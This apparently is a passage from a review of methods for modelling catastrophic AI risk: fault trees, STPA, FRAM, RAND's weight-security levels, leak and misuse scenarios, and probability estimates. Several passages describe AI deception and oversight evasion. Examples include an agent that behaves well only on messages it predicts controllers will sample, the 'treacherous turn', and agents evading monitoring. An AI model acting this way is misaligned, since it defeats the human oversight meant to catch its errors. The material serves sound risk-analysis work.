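### Choices and doubts in the diagram

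ASI-PATH also has decision nodes, which are boxes for things that people can choose to do. They come from influence diagrams, which show how one thing affects another. Barrett and Baum include five: setting up boards to review risky research, encouraging safety research, enhancing human abilities, confining the AI, and using other AIs to police it. Arrows run from each decision to the events it might influence.

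The arrows are more specific than a general list of precautions. Enhancing human abilities has arrows to the three kinds of soft takeoff but none to the hard kinds, because even enhanced people couldn't react to those in time. Review boards have a separate arrow to each way of building a seed AI. They might work well on a large project to imitate part of the human brain, but badly on an AI that emerged from existing networks with no project to review.

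The model's most unusual feature is a gate labelled "AND/OR?". Barrett and Baum use two of these in the part of the tree about safe goals, because they don't know which gate is correct. One combines failures of measures built in before takeoff with failures of measures taken during takeoff. If either kind of measure would be enough on its own, both have to fail before the AI's goals become unsafe, so the gate is AND. If both kinds are needed, a single failure is enough, so the gate is OR. The same question comes up one level down, for four measures that developers might build into the seed AI. One of them is goal stability, which means that the AI keeps the same goals while it improves itself, and safe goals may be useless without it.

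Two gates with two settings each make four possible trees. Barrett and Baum suggest calculating all four and perhaps giving each a probability. Usually, when analysts are unsure, they put a range on a number and leave the diagram alone. Here the doubt is about the diagram itself, and no amount of care with the numbers would fix a wrong gate. (Later researchers did put numbers into ASI-PATH, which the 2016 version leaves out.)

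The tree also allows for uncertainty with boxes marked "other", which cover other seed AIs, other kinds of failed attempts at safe goals, and other safety measures. These boxes keep the logic valid by making the tree cover every possibility. But nobody can take a precaution against "other" or say what evidence would show that it was becoming more likely.

### What ASI-PATH took for granted

In 2016, much of the literature expected dangerous AI to start as a seed AI that improved itself into a superintelligence, and ASI-PATH covers only that path. It doesn't include the AI that Sotala described two years later, which is dangerous in one area without being superintelligent, or the theft of an AI in *AI 2027*. The model includes adversaries, such as a rogue employee or a rival team, but they interfere with the AI's goals and don't steal a copy of it.

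The model also assumes that losing control to a superintelligence isn't a catastrophe unless the AI then causes one. Barrett and Baum call this position contestable and don't claim to hold it. Someone who disagreed would have to redraw the tree, because the three conditions about the AI's goals and actions would no longer be necessary for a catastrophe.

The self-improvement assumption has held up better than it might seem. AI companies now use their own models as agents to write code and do research, sometimes with access to the systems that train and test the next model. This looks more like a soft takeoff than a hard one. But "seed AI is created" is an event that either has or hasn't happened, and a gradual handover of research work has no obvious moment when it happens.

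Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed risk techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They concluded that fault trees and event trees might be too simple, on their own, to give much insight into catastrophic AI risk, because such risks come from interacting technical, economic and political factors. They thought variations on the trees could still be very useful, but encouraged companies to try other methods instead, including System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

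### STPA: accidents without broken parts

STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a committee or a machine, sends commands to a process, gets feedback from it and has a picture of what the process is doing. An accident can happen because a part breaks, but also because the controller's picture is out of date or a command arrives late.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* works through a hypothetical case in which an intelligence agency has legal access to the group chats of people it suspects of terrorist intentions. The agency assigns an AI agent to read the messages and flag any plan for a bombing, a job previously done by a human officer. The agent can also consult the internet, news and other intelligence.

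The analysis begins with the loss to be prevented, a bomb exploding in a crowded place. Then it identifies the hazard, a state of the system that could lead to that loss. Here the hazard is an unidentified bomb threat. The agency can't control everything a bomber does, but it can do something about unidentified threats, so the rest of the analysis concentrates on those.

The control structure comes next. Human controllers supervise the chat monitoring, including the AI agent and the officers who receive its flags. The controllers get feedback by sampling flagged and unflagged messages and by comparing the flags with threats they hear about from other sources. They can update the agent, change the terms it looks for, add a check on flagged conversations, or take the agent out of service.

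The analyst then uses STPA's four standard prompts to ask how each of these commands could be unsafe. The controllers might fail to give a necessary command, for example by leaving an inadequate agent in service. They might give an unnecessary one, such as an update that introduces new errors. They might act too late. Or they might apply a command for the wrong length of time, for example by taking the agent out of service and then putting it back because they wrongly believe it is safe.

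Finally, the analyst looks for causal scenarios that explain why a sensible person would do any of these things. In some ordinary scenarios, the controllers miscalculate the error rate from their samples, or depend on the agent so much that they tolerate its mistakes. In another, a new list of terms takes so long to approve that the suspects have changed their slang by the time it is ready.

Breaking a failure down into causes can show that the controllers made a mistake even when the agent was not at fault. In one scenario, the agent learns that certain patterns in the data predict bomb plots better than the terms its controllers chose, and it starts to rely on those patterns. The controllers sample some messages, see that the agent has ignored the terms, and order it to go back to them, which makes detection worse. The feedback was accurate and the controllers responded to it conscientiously,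 but they misunderstood what the agent was doing. In another scenario, the agent is at fault because it predicts which messages the controllers will sample and behaves well only on those. The controllers make the same mistake of trusting their samples.

A fault tree could include either scenario, but its author would have to think of it first. STPA's prompts make the analyst go through every command and every feedback channel, including those that seem to be working. In older industries, analysts using STPA have found hazards that less structured methods missed. The case for using it on AI is weaker. The paper didn't test it against other methods, and it leaves out groups of interacting AI agents, people who deliberately subvert the controls, and the managers and regulators above the controllers, all of which matter a good deal for containment.

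It is also unclear whether STPA would still be useful for an AI far more capable than its controllers. The paper points out that a chief executive controls an organisation of thousands of people who collectively know much more than the executive does, though it concedes that an AI may differ from a company in speed and in how widely it can deceive. If no workable control structure exists, trying to draw one might at least reveal that, and the designers could then decide not to build the system.

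### STPA inside an AI company

The intelligence agency example does not involve an escape attempt. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a case closer to the usual containment problem, a coding agent working inside the company that built it. They used public documents to reconstruct a generic AI company, assumed that it already had sandboxes, protected weights, monitoring and human review, and asked what could still go wrong.

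In their control structure, a safety and security team and a software engineer oversee the agent, and all three affect the company's code. One of the eight hazards they list is that the safeguards don't match what the model can do. One unsafe command that leads to this hazard is an order to shut down the agent that comes too late. This can happen even when the shutdown command itself works perfectly, because the approval procedure is slow or the warning sits in a queue.

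Carlucci and colleagues also analyzed the published safety policies of AI companies as if they were design documents, using a method related to STPA for systems that haven't been built yet. They found that the policies described an authority to pause or restrict a model without naming who held it. The policies named a controller who could widen a model's deployment, but the researchers found none who could narrow it. Companies may well have such people and not mention them, so this is direct evidence about the documents but only indirect evidence about the companies. Outsiders trying to judge whether containment would work in an emergency still can't tell who would order a pause or restriction.

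The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is used to find risks that arise from ordinary work. For example, over several months a company might grant a few exceptions to its permissions, delete alarms that have never caught anything, and send more code to the same number of reviewers. Each decision is reasonable, but they all come from the same pressure to get work done, so the safeguards all weaken at once, and a problem that gets past one is more likely to get past the others. Code written by the AI agent also accumulates, including the tests the company uses to check later code. If the agent consistently misses a certain kind of problem, the tests gradually come to miss it too.

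Carlucci and colleagues considered a FRAM scenario in which information leaks out of the company as a side effect of normal work, but dropped it as unrealistic given the controls they had assumed. That judgment holds only if those controls are in place. FRAM also assumes that everyone and everything in the system is doing its best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately tried to avoid the monitoring would violate that assumption.

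### Starting from what the system can do

STPA needs a particular organisation to analyse. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) start with the AI system instead and look for every kind of harm it might do to society. They accept that nobody can list all the ways AI could cause harm, so they sample the possibilities systematically.

The framework sorts the relevant features into four categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is what it knows about, such as biology or computer security. Affordances are the surroundings and connections that let it act, such as unrestricted internet access. Impact domains are what would be harmed, such as people's bodies, financial markets or ecosystems. Each category is divided into groups, then single features, then clusters of hazards, and finally individual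 hazards. The individual hazards are only examples, and assessors have to add their own for the system they are assessing.

For each feature, the assessors use "bottleneck analysis", in which they imagine that the feature reaches its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They also look for harm from incompetence, where a system fails at what people want, and from competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to do more damage, even though ordinary tests mostly measure incompetence. A mix of the two may be the most worrying, because a system that plans very well but understands side effects badly can carry out an unsafe plan competently.

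The third technique is to examine combinations of factors. Skilled reasoning, detailed knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a network could together allow a sophisticated attack that would not be possible with only two of them. Containment fits into the framework at this step, because withholding network access removes an affordance that the attack needs.

Assessors then trace a pathway between a feature and a harm. They can work forwards, for example from advanced reasoning to exploiting a security weakness and then to disrupting infrastructure. They can also start with a harm, such as mass manipulation, and ask what a system would need to cause it. Event trees follow the first direction and fault trees the second, and the framework recommends both diagrams as aids. For each pathway, the assessors estimate severity and likelihood in broad bands.

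Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That choice is defensible for a regulator who wants to know what to worry about. It is less helpful to an engineer who has to decide whether a particular sandbox is good enough, because the pathway through that sandbox may get only a few lines. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Fifty features make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. The framework has assessors work through pairs, but for larger groups it relies on known threats and ones that people happen to think of.

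### Failures that nobody has listed

Rasmussen could draw trees for a reactor because engineers knew its parts and had records of how those parts failed. Jackson and colleagues doubt that the method transfers easily to AI, since it relies on people being able to specify the failures in advance. Nobody designed a large AI model part by part, and it may fail in ways its developers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while running.

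Every method still needs some kind of list, but the lists differ.

| Method | What the analyst has to list | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | An outcome and the events that could cause it | Combinations of failures, and single events that are enough alone | Events nobody named, feedback loops, slow decline |
| Event tree | A starting event and the safeguards after it | Paths on which every safeguard fails | Failures with no clear beginning |
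| STPA | Losses, and who controls what | Late, missing or mistaken commands, even when every part works | Anything outside the control structure as drawn |
| FRAM | Everyday tasks and how they depend on each other | Safeguards that weaken together | Deliberate evasion |
| Wisakanto and colleagues' framework | Features of the system and areas it could harm | Overlooked hazards and dangerous pairings | Detail on any single pathway, and many larger combinations |

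STPA's list is probably the easiest to complete, because the analyst doesn't have to predict whether the damage will come from misalignment, a bug or a thief. A company may have no idea what its next model will do, but it can find out who is able to shut the model down and how long that takes. If shutdown takes an hour and the agent can do serious damage in ten minutes, there is a problem whatever the cause.

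This advantage has limits. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They also used language models to suggest causal scenarios and warn that this may have skewed what they considered. A capable AI could also use a route that isn't on the diagram, which a review of the listed commands would not reveal. For example, if stolen weights are running on someone else's computers, the company's shutdown command no longer reaches the model.

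A fault tree can include almost any kind of cause, so the usual complaint that it only deals with broken components is a little unfair. ASI-PATH, for example, includes a flawed theory of safe goals and a superintelligence that nobody can deter. But a standard fault tree lacks a procedure for noticing missing causes and a good way to show feedback loops. Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees and event trees on principle without trying them on the coding agent, so their study can't show how many of the same problems a careful tree would have caught. Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk.

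Wisakanto and colleagues separate two easily confused kinds of unexpected risk. People understand the first kind well enough but have overlooked it, perhaps because no test covered it. A systematic search can find these risks, and they make up most of what the newer methods have found so far, such as slow approvals and overworked reviewers. Nobody has noticed the second kind or would understand it, and a better diagram won't reveal it. For this kind, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend continuing to reassess the system and leaving a generous margin in the risk estimate.

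## How are theft, accidental release and misuse turned into scenarios?

Scenarios about thieves and careless employees have an advantage over scenarios about misaligned AI, because people have been stealing and losing secrets for a long time. Investigators know roughly who breaks into companies, how much money they have and what they can achieve with it. A writer can therefore start with a person and work out how they might steal or leak the model. It is harder to decide how much harm someone could do with the model once they had it.

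### Thieves and security levels

The common vocabulary for theft comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which matches five classes of attacker with five levels of security. The report concentrates on weights because a thief who has them avoids nearly all the expense of training. It cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million, while running a finished model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. A stolen copy also runs on the thief's own machines, where the developer's filters and monitoring can't reach it.

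The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff members of frontier AI companies and six information security specialists from national security agencies. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, each able to do everything the class below it can. They also listed 38 kinds of attack, including some that involve no computers, such as bribery. For each kind, the experts estimated on a scale of 1 to 5 how likely a single operation by each class would be to succeed against an average technology company with only basic protection. The researchers generally assigned a safeguard to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it is meant to stop.

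| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers with no particular target | Commercial security products and basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, and security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, and two independent layers of security |
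| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies on standard operations | Crucial protections built into hardware, and four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their few top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, and eight layers |

The same intelligence service can appear in the last two rows, because the classes describe operations, not organisations. A scenario writer therefore has to decide both who the thief is and how badly they want the model. In *AI 2027*, for example, China has one chance to steal the model. This is presumably a top-priority operation, and a company at SL4 should not count on stopping it.

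The levels estimate what it would take to stop a given attacker. To choose which level to aim for, a company needs a scenario that specifies the attacker. Strong security in one place also doesn't make up for weak security in another. If a company guards its main servers well but someone has left a second copy of the weights on a less secure machine, the thief will take that copy.

RAND suspects that its scores underestimate states, because the public record contains only operations that were discovered and disclosed. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they agreed least about the most dangerous attackers. Some thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The pairing of attackers with defences is therefore most reliable for the least dangerous attackers.

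In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Others have since begun to write detailed requirements for it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in May 2026. The standard isn't evidence that any company has reached SL5.

### Where developers stand

AI companies say little about which RAND security level they have reached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists many protections for weights, including encryption, approval by more than one person, staff screening, and sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default. It doesn't name a level or a class of attacker. Approval by more than one person is one of RAND's SL3 measures, but each level includes everything below it, so a few controls aren't enough to establish a company's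 level. OpenAI also calls its list non-exhaustive, so it may have controls that the list omits.

OpenAI presents the document as its public summary for the EU Code of Practice. The Code's benchmark for a thief is a small professional team with a limited budget, which is close to RAND's third class of attacker. A company that fully complies with the Code should therefore be somewhere near SL3 against outsiders, but this is inferred from a commitment rather than measured.

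Anthropic was more explicit in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard. It said the standard was meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most other attackers, but not states that specifically targeted the company or the most sophisticated insiders. Again this sounds roughly like SL3, and again it describes an aim. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights that the research organisation FAR.AI put online, the speaker could offer only an estimate because the information was "not publicly stated anywhere", and added that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own laptops. Secrecy about defences is partly sensible, but it forces scenario writers to guess how strong those defences are, which is the most important fact in judging whether a particular thief would succeed.

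### An insider and a supplier

Two cases in October 2026 gave outsiders a better view. On September 30, OpenAI found a recording device hidden in one of its conference rooms. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company used its own models to trace the device's origin, concluded that one of its engineers had planted it, fired the engineer and went to the FBI. Prosecutors charged the engineer with intercepting, or trying to intercept, spoken communications. The criminal complaint states that the engineer had repeatedly been near the room without authority to use it, but doesn't explain what the recordings were for.

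The accusation has the form of an insider scenario, in which an employee uses ordinary access to the building to reach the company's private conversations. OpenAI reported no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring about the weights, though a microphone could never have captured several terabytes of numbers. It is less reassuring about everything else, because a microphone could pick up a conversation about how to train the next model.

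RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers the loss of the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. Someone can give away an important insight in a brief conversation or by leaving it on a screen. The researchers adapted the 2024 framework, this time with 44 kinds of attack and five "insight security levels". A company can keep its weights in a few guarded places, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, which RAND says makes them "far harder to contain".

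Whether it is worse to lose a model's weights or the insights behind its training depends on the thief. A thief can use stolen weights almost at once, but needs chips, data and time to use stolen training insights, which rules out most criminals but not a rival state or a large company. A scenario about terrorism should probably concentrate on weights, and one about an international race should give at least as much attention to training insights.

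Insiders are also hard to place in RAND's classes. Disgruntled employees belong to the third class, so SL2 doesn't cover them, and RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. But a state can also recruit an employee or get its own candidate hired, and that insider may look the same as a disgruntled employee while having a state's resources.

Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, tested Anthropic under a programme that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that Cathedral's AI agents got in through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. Cathedral's draft report describes access to salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed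 that the agents had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they had never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

The two companies disagree about how much this matters, and both have a commercial interest in the answer. Cathedral sells security, and investors had already valued it at $1.4 billion, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). Anthropic's business depends partly on being trusted. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not disclosing all its activity, while Cathedral said it had kept its access to the data to a minimum. Anthropic also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

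The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) gives further details in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so the headline figure of 12 hours may understate the effort. Anthropic disabled the suppliers' software until the suppliers confirmed a fix. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft report and thought the problem was real. He thought it was difficult for every company that connects outside software to its systems, but that Anthropic could have managed it better.

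RAND's scoring rules help with the dispute over severity. The experts counted an attack as a success if it directly brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker needed other steps to obtain them. Controlling an office device with no useful permissions didn't count. Nobody has publicly shown that Cathedral's route led any closer to the weights, so on the available evidence the intrusion illustrates well how a supplier scenario begins but is poor evidence of how one ends. It is more worrying as a scenario about insights, because it did reach messages about advanced models.

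Outsiders can also gain use of a model through a supplier. In April 2026, outsiders gained unauthorised access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted because it was so good at finding security flaws. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* attributes this to weaknesses at third parties and to how easily people are deceived. Scenarios that end when a thief copies the weights omit this kind of access. A working login is enough for many harmful purposes, at least until the developer notices and cancels it.

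The Cathedral case also raises a problem for the attacker classes. Jackson and colleagues point out that existing frameworks for cyber risk assume human attackers with fairly stable abilities. AI agents are not human, and their abilities are not stable. RAND's feasibility scores describe what each class could do in 2024. If agents let a small company work like a much larger one, stopping the same attackers in a scenario may require a higher security level.

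### When a copy gets out

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a copy for anyone to download. A model from the French company Mistral also leaked, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. RAND cites press coverage of both leaks as evidence that leading models have already leaked irreversibly, though it treats one of the two as debatable.

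In each leak, a person decided to post the file, so neither was strictly an accident. But neither developer intended it, and nobody had to break in. Both developers had given copies to people outside the company and were relying on all of them not to share the files. Suppose each person with a copy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of letting it out in a given year. The chance of a leak that year is then about 2% with 20 such people and about 63% with 1,000.

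This is why the number of people with access was one of the sharper disagreements among RAND's experts. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's compromise is to let people work with the model through software that makes copying difficult. In a scenario, this means that some people can use the weights without being in a position to lose them.

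Meta asked websites to remove copies of LLaMA, but it couldn't recall the model. Each copy is complete, costs almost nothing to duplicate, and runs without contacting Meta. The developer can't correct a flaw in the copies, withdraw a user's access or even count them. A scenario of accidental release therefore includes very few events after the release itself. The outcome depends on how many people had access beforehand and what the model could do.

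An irreversible leak isn't necessarily disastrous, though. In July 2023, Meta itself published the weights of LLaMA's successor for almost anyone to use. The LLaMA leak showed how quickly a developer can lose control of a file, but it is little evidence of how much damage a far more capable model would do.

People often compare leaked models with pathogens that escape from laboratories. The comparison works well for the cause, since in both cases trained people handle something dangerous every day, usually without incident, until one lapse lets it out. In both cases, preventing the release is also much easier than dealing with it afterwards.

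The analogy with laboratory leaks works less well for what happens after the release. In 2004, the SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing, infected nine people and killed one before health authorities stopped the outbreak by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. The virus spread without anyone intending it to, but someone has to download and run a leaked model and, for the worst outcomes, intend harm. A model that could copy itself would be an exception. A leak is also harder to end than an outbreak, because a file can't be quarantined and one surviving copy is enough to spread it again.

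The danger also changes differently over time. People develop immunity to a virus, and defenders can similarly prepare for what a known model can do, but users may also learn to get more out of the model than its developer did. OpenAI treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound because better techniques and supporting software can reveal more later. The developer can respond to such a discovery by adding safeguards to a model on its own servers, but it can't add them to a leaked copy. A scenario that relies on the last test before the leak may therefore underestimate the harm.

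### From a harm threshold to a misuse scenario

Misuse scenarios, by contrast, tend to start with an amount of harm. OpenAI's framework covers foreseeable risks that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. These figures match those in California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI (2026) says that the document explains how the company meets legal requirements, and that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A scenario can therefore far exceed the newer document's threshold and still fall well below the older one's.

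The next step is to identify the domains in which a model could plausibly cause that much harm. OpenAI names four: cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation and loss of control. For the first two, it describes who might misuse the model and how much the model would help them, and it sorts this extra help, called uplift, into tiers.

| Tier | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological weapons |
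|---|---|---|
| 1 | About as much help as public sources give, or practical help with known methods | Little more than a search engine gives, or minor help to experts |
| 2 | Substantial uplift to small organisations, which can then attack on a larger scale | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats |
| 3 | New kinds of attack on well-defended targets, with little or no human help | Help for an expert in developing a dangerous new threat, or a biological threat made without human help |

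In misuse scenarios, the actors matter as much as the technology. A model that helps novices might let many more people make the worst weapon already available. Helping experts to create something new changes the worst case, though the number of people able to cause harm may hardly change. The two scenarios need different safeguards. Filtering ordinary users' requests is a natural defence against novices, but experts may have legitimate reasons for most of what they ask.

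Measuring uplift also requires a baseline. For novices, OpenAI uses unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Because this baseline is fixed, the measured uplift doesn't shrink when other companies' models improve, but it also doesn't show how much the model adds to what a novice could already get elsewhere.

Many steps still separate the tier from the 50 deaths. A novice who can create a known biological threat would have to want to do so, obtain materials, avoid detection and overcome whatever response followed. OpenAI says it models these risks and estimates their severity and probability, but its public framework sets out the tiers without the steps that lead from a tier to a number of victims. Jackson and colleagues find that most work on catastrophic misuse is still qualitative, although some researchers have begun to quantify each step.

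Nuclear weapons show why the rest of the chain matters. OpenAI notes that much of the necessary expertise is classified and that fissile material and specialised equipment are very hard to obtain. Better advice from a model doesn't remove those barriers, and researchers can't fully study the question without classified information. OpenAI therefore focuses mostly on biological and chemical threats, and prioritises biological ones because they could be more severe.

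OpenAI can't test directly whether a model would contribute to a catastrophe, so it tests for related abilities as a proxy. These tests are better at ruling a tier out than at confirming it. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a tier it couldn't rule out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic did the same in May 2025, when it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain such weapons.

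Under Anthropic's policy at the time, reaching that threshold called for stronger filters on the product and stronger security for the weights. Filters protect against a customer who asks for help with a weapon, but someone who steals the model can run it without them. A misuse scenario serious enough to justify the filters therefore makes theft of the model serious too.

The harm threshold applies to a "single incident", which narrows what counts. A thousand separate AI-assisted attacks costing $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage, but none of them would come near the threshold. OpenAI's cyber tiers partly correct for this by including attackers who use AI to increase the scale of their operations. The threshold also leaves out harms that don't occur as incidents, such as manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory, and thinks that monitoring a model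 after release may work better against influence campaigns than testing it beforehand.

### If a similar model is free to download

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the best of these models are only months behind the best closed ones. This complicates theft scenarios, because if a criminal can wait a few months and download something nearly as good, an expensive defence seems to achieve only a short delay. RAND partly agrees, since it sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public. The higher security levels are expensive and also slow down research, and experts disagreed most about the measures that would slow it.

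The objection is strong when it concerns an old model. Guarding a two-year-old system like a state secret makes little sense if a better one is on a public website. The objection is much weaker for a developer's newest model, which may be well ahead of anything the developer sells, let alone anything it gives away, so a thief would get capabilities that others won't have soon.

How much the delay helps depends on what people do with it. In cybersecurity, a few months can be very valuable, because a developer can give a new model to trusted defenders first, and they can find and repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable. In biology, the same few months help less, because developing a vaccine or stockpiling equipment often takes longer. The argument for protecting weights in biology depends more on whether open-weight developers will also hold back their most dangerous models or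 find a way to release them without the dangerous abilities, since otherwise security at the leading companies mostly postpones the problem.

The lag isn't fixed either. Theft could shorten it, because a thief can publish the weights or use the stolen model to improve another. A state in a close race may also steal a model solely to be a few months ahead, as in *AI 2027*. A slightly worse model being available online wouldn't make that scenario any less likely.

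The objection is best treated as a question about which baseline to use. The EU Code compares each model with what people can get now, exempting a model from its security duties if a stronger one can already be downloaded. This is the right comparison for deciding whether securing one more model's weights will help, but it can hide gradual change. If several developers publish models that are each slightly more useful to a novice than the last, each can truthfully say that its own model added very little, even after the novice has become dangerous. OpenAI's 2021 baseline would show that change, though by then there might be no weights still worth protecting.

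## How are probabilities put on a scenario, and can they be trusted?

OpenAI's framework gives a figure for the harm it is meant to prevent, but OpenAI has published no figures for the steps that would lead to that harm. Several research groups have tried to estimate such steps. Their methods range from multiplying six guesses to running simulations on expert panels' answers, but all of them split a scenario into parts, estimate each part and combine the estimates. The final probability depends on how good the estimates are and on how the parts relate to one another, and these relationships are harder to check than the estimates.

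### Multiplying six numbers

ASI-PATH, the fault tree for superintelligence, first appeared without probabilities. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) added some. A catastrophe requires all six conditions in the tree, so the paper multiplies six probabilities together. It sets three of these to 1, which amounts to assuming that superintelligence is possible, that people build a seed AI and that nothing deters it. It takes the other three from a published disagreement between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

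Part of that disagreement is about whether people would notice a dangerous AI in time to contain it. Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to strike. Goertzel doubts that an AI less clever than people could keep up such an elaborate lie, and expects it to give itself away while people can still reprogram it or shut it down. Bostrom also thinks it is very hard to give an AI human values, while Goertzel thinks it is only somewhat harder than teaching it other complicated things. If people fail, Bostrom expects the AI to protect whatever goals it has. Goertzel thinks superintelligent minds may converge on shared values, which people might or might not like.

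| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| The AI fails to make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.905 |
| All three together | 0.51 | 0.10 | | 0.25 |

Baum and colleagues inferred these figures from the arguments of Bostrom and Goertzel, who did not supply them. They chose the weights according to whose argument they found stronger on each point. The result is a 25% chance of catastrophe, in a range from 10% to 51%. Equal weights give 26%.

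Baum and colleagues think 25% is probably too high, perhaps by orders of magnitude, because it isn't certain that people will build a seed AI. They add that Bostrom and Goertzel could both be wrong, in which case the probability could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1. The fivefold gap between the two totals is more reliable than either total. If Bostrom and Goertzel agree about the three conditions set to 1, lowering any of these values shrinks both totals in proportion and leaves the ratio unchanged. But Baum and colleagues also remark that both writers would seem to see a major risk, since even 10% is very high, and this depends entirely on setting those three conditions to 1.

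The weights affect the total probability less than one might expect. For containment, Baum and colleagues put 90% of the weight on Goertzel's view, partly because the AI of 2017 could recognise faces but was far from able to outwit people with elaborate lies. That reason is weaker now, as experts at a recent workshop on risk modelling, described by Jackson and colleagues, worried about models that can detect when they are being tested. Yet reversing the weights on containment would raise the total only from 25% to 29%, because the paper assigns the two writers containment probabilities just ten percentage points apart.

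Averaging row by row also assumes that Bostrom could be right about containment while Goertzel is right about goals. Someone who thought one of them was right about everything, but had no idea which, should average the two totals instead, which gives 31% rather than 26%.

### Six premises, each assuming the last

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also multiplied six probabilities in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), but each was conditional on all the earlier premises being true. He was estimating the chance that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The systems he considered can make and carry out plans, understand what it would mean to gain power over people, and beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy.

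| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
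| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives a 65% probability to a trillion dollars of damage, assuming that dangerous systems are easier to build than safe ones and still tempting to use. Without that assumption, such damage sounds unlikely. Estimating each premise as if the earlier ones were true is the right way to multiply probabilities when one event makes another more likely, provided that the estimator can really imagine those earlier premises coming true.

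Carlsmith counts physical constraints and monitoring among the factors that determine how hard it is to build a system that behaves safely in practice, which is the subject of the third premise. People's ability to contain and correct early failures affects the next two. Because containment has no premise of its own, a reader can't look up how much a better sandbox would lower the total probability, as ASI-PATH allows at least in principle.

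In May 2022, about a year after making the estimate public, Carlsmith raised it to more than 10%. Because the estimate is a product of several probabilities, small increases in each can double it. Raising the first five premises to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46% would be enough, and few people could say with confidence that 46% was a better guess than 40%. Carlsmith acknowledged this uncertainty, reporting that low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and that the central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending partly on mood.

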